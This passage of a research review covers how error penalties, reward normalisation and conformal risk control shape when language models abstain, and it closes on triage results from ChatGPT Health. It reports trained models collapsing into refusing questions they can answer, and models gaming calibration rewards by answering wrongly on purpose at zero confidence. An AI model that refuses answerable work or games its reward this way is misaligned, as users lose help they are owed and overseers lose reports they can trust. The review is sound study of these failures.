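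| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 100 | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 right, 4 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 right, 4 abstentions, 2 wrong | 100 | +0.59 | +0.57 | −1.73 |

He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes are rare and become rarer as training goes on.

Normalisation would also remove the difference between the penalties in the triage example. Suppose a developer knows how each case turned out and sets the reward to −20 for reassuring a patient with an emergency, −1 for a needless hospital visit and 0 for the right advice. Each patient's group then contains at most two reward values. After normalisation, an emergency pushes the assistant towards hospital as hard as a non-emergency pushes it towards reassurance. Non-emergencies are nine times as common, so the assistant learns to reassure everyone. Without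 the division, the push from an emergency is 20 times as strong, and the assistant learns to send these patients to hospital.

Che and colleagues find the same effect in a model that seldom answers. Each group of $G$ replies then contains at most one answer, and the rest are abstentions. The answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average effect on answering is proportional to $2p-1$, so training favours answering whenever $p$ is above 50%. A penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 82%, but the model learns to answer questions with only a 60% chance of being right. When answers are more common and groups are large, training favours answering above the intended threshold and discourages it below. For questions between 50% and 82%, the two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly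 one in $G$, so group size determines how often the model abstains.

A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Mohamadi and colleagues trained that way, which may be why their different penalties produced clearly different models. *TruthRL* normalises, but its penalty is already 1, the value that normalisation gives every penalty.

### The collapse into refusal

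Che and colleagues prove that error penalties can also teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. Suppose the model answers with probability $a=\sigma(v)$ and otherwise abstains, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. Answering earns $m=p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. Developers expect the usual KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, to prevent drastic changes. The combined push on $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big],$$

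where $v_0$ is the starting value. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which pulls $v$ back towards $v_0$. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again, from either source.

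This does lasting damage because a real model uses the same parameters for all questions. If every question had its own $v$, each $v$ would settle where the bracket is zero, at $v_0+m/\beta$, which is high for questions worth answering and low for the rest. In one of the team's simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. At a penalty of 4.5, answering an easy question scores 0.45 on average and answering a hard one scores −3.4. The hard questions therefore have a much larger effect on the shared parameters, and they lower the answer rate on the easy questions too. By the time the model could learn to treat the two kinds differently, it answers so rarely that few answers are left to train on.

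The KL penalty is also too small to prevent this. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, a trained model that always abstains has a divergence from it of $\log(1/0.12)\approx2.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.02 points, while answering 88% of the questions in the simulation loses about 1.3 points. The divergence stays small because it averages over the trained model's replies, so replies that the model has stopped giving hardly count. The reverse divergence averages over the starting model's replies and grows without limit as the trained model stops answering. Che and colleagues show that penalising the reverse divergence would keep the answer rate above a minimum, but RLHF doesn't use it.

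In the models they analyse, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The same few parameters, reading a confidence signal of limited range, decide whether to answer each question.
- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model samples during training.

A developer who watches only the average reward would see it climb from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

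The team then tested real language models on short factual questions. Each reply had to begin with one of two words, one of which ended the reply as a refusal. The training set mixed questions that the model usually got right with questions that it usually got wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers tracked a separate set of 500 questions that it could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout, so it had not lost the knowledge.

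A control experiment switched off the reward from the difficult questions and left everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the difficult questions caused the collapse. In the collapsed model, the push from the reward measured 0, compared with 108 in the control, and the pull from the KL penalty had almost vanished too.

A 7-billion-parameter model, tested in a single run, also began refusing almost every question within ten steps. It had started out answering only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. It then answered only about one in 10,000 of them for about 6,000 steps before recovering. The median answer rate on these questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many of them.

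Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet the first condition, and both of their models come from one family. Their models also had to decide whether to abstain with the first word, before any reasoning, while those of Mohamadi and colleagues reasoned first. Even so, something similar happened in the logic-puzzle experiments. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% about a quarter of the way through training and then fell back to 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning when to abstain, but it also looks like a collapse followed by a recovery. At a penalty of 20, the model refused everything, which may be a collapse that lasted until training ended. These runs had no KL penalty, so they can't show whether one would have helped.

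The first condition becomes easier to meet as the penalty grows. With a penalty of 1, answering everything loses points only if the model is wrong more than half the time, but with a penalty of 99, being wrong more than 1% of the time is enough. The collapse is therefore most likely when wrong answers are much worse than abstaining, which is when a developer would most want a penalty.

### Training a confidence report instead

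The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$. The developer chooses a threshold later and withholds answers whose reported confidence is too low. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha\,Y+1-(Y-c)^2.$$

The last part is the Brier score, which gives the highest expected reward when the reported confidence $c$ equals the true probability $p$. Its average gradient with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, which depends only on the gap between the two. Low confidence doesn't scale this gradient down, so training raises a report that has fallen too low.

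The weight $\alpha$ on being right is necessary because a model can report its confidence perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. The table shows the average reward on a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Tries, and reports 30% | Answers wrongly on purpose, and reports 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
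| 1 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1 |

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. With a reward for correctness alone, the model got 21% of the hardest questions right. This fell to 20% when the correctness reward and the Brier score had equal weight, to 10% when correctness had half the weight of the Brier score, and to zero with the Brier score alone. The drop varied a lot between datasets. At half weight, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to zero on another.

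Setting the weights equal gives an earlier method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1, because at exactly 1 a model that is always wrong and reports that its answers are wrong has no incentive to improve. They used a weight of 2 in their experiments.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score on a toy task. The model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the logarithmic penalty having no limit. But Tan and colleagues prove that some rewards with unlimited penalties are safe, provided that an honest model's expected reward always rises with its chance of being right. One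 such reward gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence.

That reward could suit severe errors better than the Brier score. At a penalty of 50, a model should abstain unless it is at least 98% likely to be right. A model that reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time would therefore answer questions on which it should abstain. The Brier score penalises this overconfidence by only 0.0016, while the alternative reward penalises it by 0.040, about 25 times as much. The alternative matched the other rewards on most of the datasets, but on one set of mathematics problems it lowered accuracy on the easier questions from 53% to 33%.

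In the team's simulation at a penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answers 47% of the questions and earns 0.199 points per question. The policy from error-penalised training answered none, while the policy using the confidence report answered 44% and earned 0.194. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, training the report raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these tests, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. The experiments did not test whether the repair works when the model has to write its confidence in words.

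### Putting the target in the prompt

A model that reports its confidence can be used with any penalty, whereas Mohamadi et al. needed a new model for each one. He et al. keep abstention as an action but train one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. A target of $t=0.9$ means the model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, and the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)=9$.

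An earlier method, *explicit risk thresholding*, used the same reward with random targets, but it failed because the model's error rate hardly changed with the target. Its developers blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. Mohamadi et al. suggested that one model might not have the capacity to learn every level of caution. He et al. instead blame two faults in the training and make three changes.

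They leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that a larger penalty produces a larger push. This exposes the second fault, which is that the penalty grows without limit as the target nears 1, and a few questions with high targets can then swamp the rest. To control this, they multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. The average reward for answering becomes

$$(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t),$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so the right decision is the same for every $b$.

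| Target | Right / wrong with $b=0$ | Right / wrong with $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.1 / −0.9 |
| 0.99 | +1 / −99 | +0.01 / −0.99 |

With $b=0$, the model learned to tell targets apart early on, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With $b=1$, it never learned to tell them apart. The third change is therefore to raise $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The full method is called RLEC.

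He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, with targets between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. With RLEC, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect with *TruthRL*, ordinary training or the older method. It also stopped having an effect with RLEC when the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, which is good evidence for their explanation.

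The explanation is less complete for the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with the penalty in the prompt. They had already left out the division, yet raising the penalty from 0 to 10 changed its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 between their separate models. The model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty of 3.6. Large penalties may have dominated training, as the second fault described by He and colleagues would predict, but nobody has rerun that experiment with scaled rewards.

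At the highest target, 90%, RLEC's accuracy was only 81%. With a penalty of 9, answers that are right 81% of the time lose an average of 0.9 points each, so abstaining would be better. The shortfall is concentrated in factual recall. Pooled over all questions and targets, accuracy missed the target by an average of 1.3 percentage points, but on a test of obscure facts it missed by 38. The model had learned to follow the target where it could judge its chances of being right, as in mathematics, but much less where it couldn't.

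### Should abstention be an action?

Che et al. and He et al. agree that group normalisation erases the penalty. Che et al. would never train abstention as an action, but He et al. do so successfully.

In theory the two approaches reward the same behaviour. A model that reports a confidence $c$ answers at every target below $c$. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the scaled RLEC reward is $c-c^2/2$ for a right answer and $-c^2/2$ for a wrong one. Doubling these gives $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues prove. This is Schervish's method of building a scoring rule from decisions, with abstention as one of the choices.

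RLEC may have avoided the collapse because its training didn't meet the first condition. One prompt in ten had a target of 0, where answering is always the better choice, and the rest had targets spread evenly up to 0.9.

Early in training, when the rewards are unscaled, the average penalty is about 1.4 and the break-even accuracy is about 58%. By the end, when the rewards are scaled, the break-even accuracy is about 41%. A model trained only on targets above 0.9 would have no such protection.

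Direct comparisons slightly favour training abstention as an action. He et al. compared RLEC with RLCR, withholding RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the target $t$. In the table, a right answer scores $1-t$ and a wrong one scores $-t$, and the scores are averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9.

| | RLCR, 4B model | RLEC, 4B model | RLCR, 30B model | RLEC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
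| Average shortfall from the target | 9.0 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Score | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on mathematics problems. At penalties of 0 and 1, their separate models and RLCR did about equally well. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to fewer than 3% of the problems, but their model got 63% right and RLCR 43%.

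Coarse confidence reports may explain part of that gap. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1. Any threshold above 0.9 therefore admits only answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, so penalties of 10 and 1,000 lead to the same decisions. On competition mathematics, RLEC responded to targets in steps of 0.01, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range not used in its training. But neither comparison tested the repair as Che and colleagues ran it, with a correctness weight of 2 and a confidence read from inside the model, which need not be a round number.

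### Severe penalties and free-form advice

A target of 90% corresponds to a penalty of only 9. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as an abstention, the target has to be 98%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 99.9%. Such targets are hard to learn because training produces few errors that could teach the model the difference between them. When a model has a 99% chance of being right, a group of eight replies contains a wrong answer about 8% of the time, and at 99.9%, less than 1% of the time. Such targets are also hard to check, since confirming an accuracy of 99.9% takes about 3,000 consecutive answers without an error.

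All of these experiments also give every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, however harmful it is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of errors, and say that a penalty matched to real harm would be impractical because it would depend on the problem, the application and the users. A developer could use a cost table as the reward, as in the triage example, but would first need a source for the costs.

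Free-form advice poses a more basic problem because it has no answer key. A reply to a worried patient may contain ten claims, two warnings and a question, and whether it was good advice may depend on what happens a week later. Che and colleagues limit their conclusions to answers that a program can grade. They note that if an AI judge sometimes gives credit for hedged text, the incentive to report confidence honestly weakens in proportion. Using a reward model as the grader also brings back its biases, such as the preference Fein and colleagues measured for wrong answers without a warning.

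## Can a threshold set after training handle the costs?

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and control which of its answers reach the user. Each answer gets a confidence score, and the system abstains if the score is below a cut-off. The developer chooses the cut-off using experts' verdicts on a sample of answers.

The score can come from several places:

- *Stated confidence*: the model reports how sure it is, either because a prompt asks or because training taught it to, as in the previous section.
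- *Token probability*: the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.
- *Agreement*: how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.
- *A probe*: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right.

### Why the scores need not be calibrated

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. By Chow's rule, the assistant should then answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Suppose also that experts review 1,000 of its answers and find the following.

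| Stated confidence | Answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 95% |
| 95% | 300 | 80% |
| 90% | 300 | 50% |

If the developer trusted the assistant's stated confidence, the assistant would answer every question and lose 1.3 points per question on average. The reviewed cases show that only the answers stated at 99% are worth giving. With the cut-off at 99%, the assistant gains 0.2 points per question. It is still overconfident, but this does no harm, because if it had stated 60%, 40% and 20%, the developer would have put the cut-off at 60% and let through the same answers.

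The cut-off therefore needs only a ranking in which right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Recalibrating the scores can't change the AUROC if it keeps their order, as Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

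A threshold cannot correct scores that rank right and wrong answers poorly. The table below is for an assistant that is right 80% of the time and answers only the higher-scoring half of its questions. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 7% |
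| 0.95 | 1% |

With a penalty of 19, answering has a net benefit only if fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong. Only the best of these four rankings keeps errors below that limit when half of the questions are answered. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that selective answering can fail when classifying clinical conditions, and that common summary measures can hide the failure.

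Calibration matters again when errors on different questions do different amounts of harm. Suppose an answer about a film has a 30% chance of being wrong, with a harm of 1, and an answer about a dose has a 1% chance of being wrong, with a harm of 20. The expected harms are 0.3 and 0.2, so the system should withhold the film answer first. If the model estimates the chances of error at 3% and 0.5%, it still ranks the answers correctly by how likely they are to be wrong. But the expected harms become 0.03 and 0.1, and the system would withhold the dose answer first. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each level of harm, but then needs enough reviewed cases at each level.

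### A guarantee for the average cost

A cut-off that did well on the reviewed cases may have been lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a correction for this. Let $\lambda$ be the level of caution, such as the cut-off, and let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss that the $n$ reviewed cases would have caused at that level. If no loss can exceed $B$ and the developer permits an average loss of $\alpha$, the rule is to choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

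$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$, whatever model produced the scores and however badly calibrated they are.

The proof compares the actual rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the next case's loss. If all $n+1$ losses were known, the developer could choose the least cautious level at which their average was at most $\alpha$. The next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that level would also be at most $\alpha$. In practice the next loss is unknown, so the actual rule substitutes the largest possible loss, $B$. This makes it at least as cautious as the hypothetical rule, and more caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

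This argument assumes that the reviewed cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same stream of users. It also assumes that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and that the most cautious setting meets the target.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to a language model, Gemini Pro. For each question, the model gave one main answer and ten further samples. The confidence score was the number of samples that the model judged to match the main answer. A wrong answer had a loss of 1, and a right answer or an abstention had a loss of 0. The method kept the error rate within its limit on two sets of questions. On the set with many long answers, it abstained much less than a method based on token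 probabilities.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, including those the assistant doesn't answer. If the limit is 5% and the assistant answers only a fifth of the questions, up to a quarter of its answers can be wrong. A limit on the share of answers that are wrong would be more useful to readers, but that share can rise as the cut-off gets stricter, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

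### How many cases experts must review

Multiplying the rule by $n+1$ makes the price of severe errors plain. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, the losses on the reviewed cases, plus $B$ for the unseen one, must fit within a budget of $(n+1)\alpha$. If the worst error costs 1,000 and the permitted average is 1, then even with no observed loss

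$$1{,}000\le (n+1)\times 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge 999.$$

| Worst cost | Permitted average cost | Cases needed with no observed loss | Cases needed if one worst-cost error gets past the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 39 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9,999 | 19,999 |

With fewer than 999 cases, no cut-off satisfies the rule, and the system falls back on the most cautious setting, which usually means abstaining on everything. Recording every loss above 100 as 100 would lower the number of cases needed to 99, but the guarantee would then cover only the capped losses.

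Even 999 error-free cases don't ensure that the chosen cut-off has a true average cost of at most 1. The guarantee is an average over all the samples that experts might have reviewed, and some samples contain fewer errors than the true error rate would predict. On its own, a limit of 1 still allows up to a 10% chance that the chosen cut-off has a true average cost of 10 or more. If every error costs 1,000, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that a cut-off fixed in advance costs at most 1 on average must confirm an error rate of at most 0.1%, which again takes about 3,000 error-free cases. A standard bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues discuss, which ignores how rare errors are, would require about 1.5 million.

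### When the average hides the dangerous cases

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. For each patient, the system listed the outcomes it could not rule out and released the patient without human review only if the list contained survival alone. The developer aimed for the list to include the true outcome 90% of the time.

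The researchers first adjusted the scores to the death rate in this group, which was lower than in the group used to train the model. For one of their two models, this cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 43%, and the lists still included the true outcome 91% of the time. But the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Only 23% of all the patients died, so the lists could leave out death for up to 44% of those who died and still include the true outcome 90% of the time overall.

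A separate cut-off for each outcome reduced the released deaths to 1.7%, but it sent 96% of patients to review. A target of 90% needs at least nine reviewed deaths, calculated as in the first row of the table above, but the samples used to set the cut-offs contained about seven on average. Stricter targets need many more. To release at most 1% of emergencies, a developer would need 99 reviewed emergencies, or about 990 patients if one in ten has an emergency. The audit's percentages are rough because it used the same 123 people for all its tests, but the minimum counts are exact.

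The adjustment kept the patients in the same order, so it did not affect the separate cut-offs, which use only the order within each outcome. It moved the shared cut-off because that also depends on how the score for death compares with the score for survival.

The guarantee can also fail when the cases change. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, four conformal methods were meant to include the right cancer subtype 95% of the time, but none exceeded about 85% on patients from a new source. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a system kept fewer cases when the images came from another source (11.5% instead of 32%), but its error rate on the cases it kept still rose from about 2% to 7%.

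A guarantee can hold on average but fail for one group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports 90% coverage over all patients but 82% in a subgroup whose records had few gaps. Related cases are also a problem, because a thousand reviewed replies from one hospital contain less information than a thousand from different hospitals. In *PathoSafe*, a guarantee calculated as if cells from the same microscope slides were separate cases held in only 20% of repeated tests. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed model, so a developer who updates the assistant needs new reviews.

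### Confidence after preference training

A cut-off works only as well as the scores it is applied to, and preference training changes those scores. Early evidence on whether it makes them less well calibrated was mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with the first observation of the problem. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that most of the loss of calibration came from training on example answers and that RLHF added little. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF even improved the calibration of one base model slightly.

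Xiao and colleagues measured gaps of 14 to 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in preference-trained models answering multiple-choice questions. They attribute the gaps to *preference collapse*, in which a model favours the winning reply more strongly than the judges did. The exact solution of the RLHF objective does this whenever $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is below 1. If 90% of judges prefer one of two replies that were equally likely at the start, the trained assistant gives that reply 90% of the time with $\beta=1$, but 98.8% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. According to Xiao and colleagues, the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further training on questions from the relevant field reduced the gaps to between 2 and 7 points.

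*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on identical data. A small model trained to imitate right answers was well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. For most tasks, each DPO pair consisted of the right label and a wrong one, so the judges' preference for confident wording can't explain the worse calibration on those tasks.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their finished versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Errors with a token probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the finished versions. The finished versions also gave more right answers above that cut-off, so the counts below include both.

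| Model | Answers above the 95% cut-off, base → finished | Share of those that are right, base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 25% | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% → 31% | 97% → 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% → 25% | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% → 24% | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% → 39% | 96% → 77% |

A developer who kept the old cut-off after training would let through far more errors. Choosing a new cut-off on reviewed answers might recover some of the loss, but the counts at 95% don't show how much. A score based on agreement among samples, though, ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance after training, with an AUROC of 0.51 in the finished models compared with 0.78 in the base models. In 68% of the confident errors, repeated sampling produced the same false name. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had warned that agreement can't detect an error the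 model makes with complete confidence.

Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies at the time of use, including asking the model to correct itself. They removed at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers. A version of DPO that limits how far training can push two replies apart did better, with up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. The finished models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison with base models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

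### What stated confidence measures

Kumaran asked whether a model's stated confidence estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

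Such a gap could arise even if the ratings measured only the chance of being right, because the model might abstain whenever its rating was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The ratings seem to partly reflect a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with the evidence for it.

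| Score, models without reasoning | AUROC for being right |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 |
| Confidence in words | 0.53–0.65 |
| Confidence as a number | 0.51–0.68 |

Token probabilities are therefore a better basis for a cut-off in these models. This advantage disappeared in models that reason before answering, where stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. On one test, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so a cut-off on stated confidence could separate very few of them.

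Probes didn't solve the problem either. Kumaran trained simple linear probes on the internal state of Gemma 4 just after it had answered. They predicted its later decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the model's other scores combined. A more complex probe might do better.

The results are also evidence against letting the model decide whether to abstain. All eight models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference was never more than 26 percentage points.

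### Long replies

Most of these experiments used short answers. In a long reply, all the danger may be in one sentence, and averaging the word probabilities over the whole reply can hide it. Suppose that in a 100-word reply, the model gave the number in a dose a probability of 5% and every other word 99.9%. The geometric mean, the score Huang and colleagues used, is 97%, so the reply passes a 95% cut-off.

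Agreement has a similar weakness. Ten replies about a medicine may agree on what it treats, how it works and when to take it, but differ on the dose. A judge that compares whole replies could easily count them as matching.

Scoring each sentence separately would help. Tan and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to attach a confidence to every sentence and rewards it according to whether the sentence is true. The cut-off for a sentence about a dose could then be stricter than for one about the drug's history. But ten independent claims that are each 99% likely to be right have only about a 90% chance of all being right. Sentence scores also can't catch a missing warning, because there is no sentence to score.

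Long replies also make the reviewed cases less reliable. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked by hand how well automatic methods could tell whether a long answer agreed with the correct one. On 100 answers, a common measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes, a simpler one made 13, and a language model made 4. The team could therefore guarantee only that the true error rate was at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. That margin may be acceptable when the limit is 20%, but it is useless for a dangerous error that must occur in fewer than one reply in a thousand. Such cases need human experts, who have to read the whole reply.

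### The cost of deferral

In the triage example, a nurse who settled every case correctly at a cost of 0.3 was the best choice whenever the chance of an emergency was between 1.5% and 70%. Real reviewers make mistakes, and patients have to wait for them. Suppose the nurse misses one emergency in ten, and waiting costs 4 for every patient who has an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is $p$, passing the case to the nurse now costs

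$$0.3+p\,(0.1\times 20+4)=0.3+6p.$$

The nurse is then the best choice only between about 2% and 10%. The patients in the example are at exactly 10%, where going straight to hospital is just as good.

Deferred cases also tend to be harder than average, so reviewers may make more errors on them than their usual error rate suggests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a system's accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when it answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The system still missed 39% of the abnormal images it answered, and most of the remaining abnormal images were among the deferred cases. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* therefore requires guarantees both on the error rate among patients the system acts on and, for every deferred patient, on a list of possible diagnoses that must include the true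 one at a chosen rate.

The guarantee of conformal risk control fails when deferrals count as losses, because more caution can then raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their repair counts each case at the highest loss it would have at the chosen level of caution or any stricter one. If the nurse is always right and each deferral counts as a loss of 0.3, the repair counts every right answer as a loss of 0.3 too. The method can then never certify an average loss below 0.3, which deferring every case would achieve anyway. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develop alternatives. The first replaces the condition that more caution never raises the loss with a requirement that the chosen setting be stable when the reviewed cases change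 slightly. A developer can also apply the original guarantee to wrong answers alone and count deferrals separately.

In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between coverage and cost in emergency departments. Their system, a purpose-built classifier rather than a chat assistant, predicts urgency on a five-level scale from vital signs and the patient's main complaint. The penalty grows with the number of levels by which a prediction is wrong, and is three times as large per level for under-triage as for over-triage.

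| Coverage | Average penalty, first dataset | Average penalty, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.406 | 0.458 |
| 90% | 0.291 | 0.328 |
| 80% | 0.208 | 0.247 |

These averages include only the cases the system kept. On the first dataset, they imply that the deferred fifth would have had an average penalty of about 1.2, nearly six times that of the rest. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on the penalty assigned to staff time and staff mistakes. If that penalty is 1.2 per deferred case, deferring a tenth of the patients lowers the overall average from 0.406 to 0.382, but deferring a fifth brings it back to 0.406.

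The score used to choose which cases to defer matters as much as the number deferred. With the same predictions and 80% of cases kept, the average penalty was 0.315 when the system kept the cases with the highest predicted probability and 0.239 when it kept those with the lowest expected penalty. Using the system's own score, learned with the penalties taken into account, lowered it to 0.208. Qiang and colleagues tried cost ratios only up to 5. With no cases deferred, raising the ratio from 1 to 5 reduced under-triage from 13.0% to 8.0% of cases and increased over-triage from 12.6% to 18.5%.

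## Which error costs do assistants act on in medical triage?

An assistant that advises people about symptoms has to choose between reassuring them and sending them to hospital. Even if nobody has specified the costs of each error, its choices imply a ratio between the cost of missing an emergency and the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit. Researchers have studied this implied ratio more closely in medical triage than in any other use of trained assistants.

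### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results, making 60 case descriptions, or *vignettes*. The team ran every vignette in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

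The assistant had to choose one of four urgency levels, and three doctors decided which was right. For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
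| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

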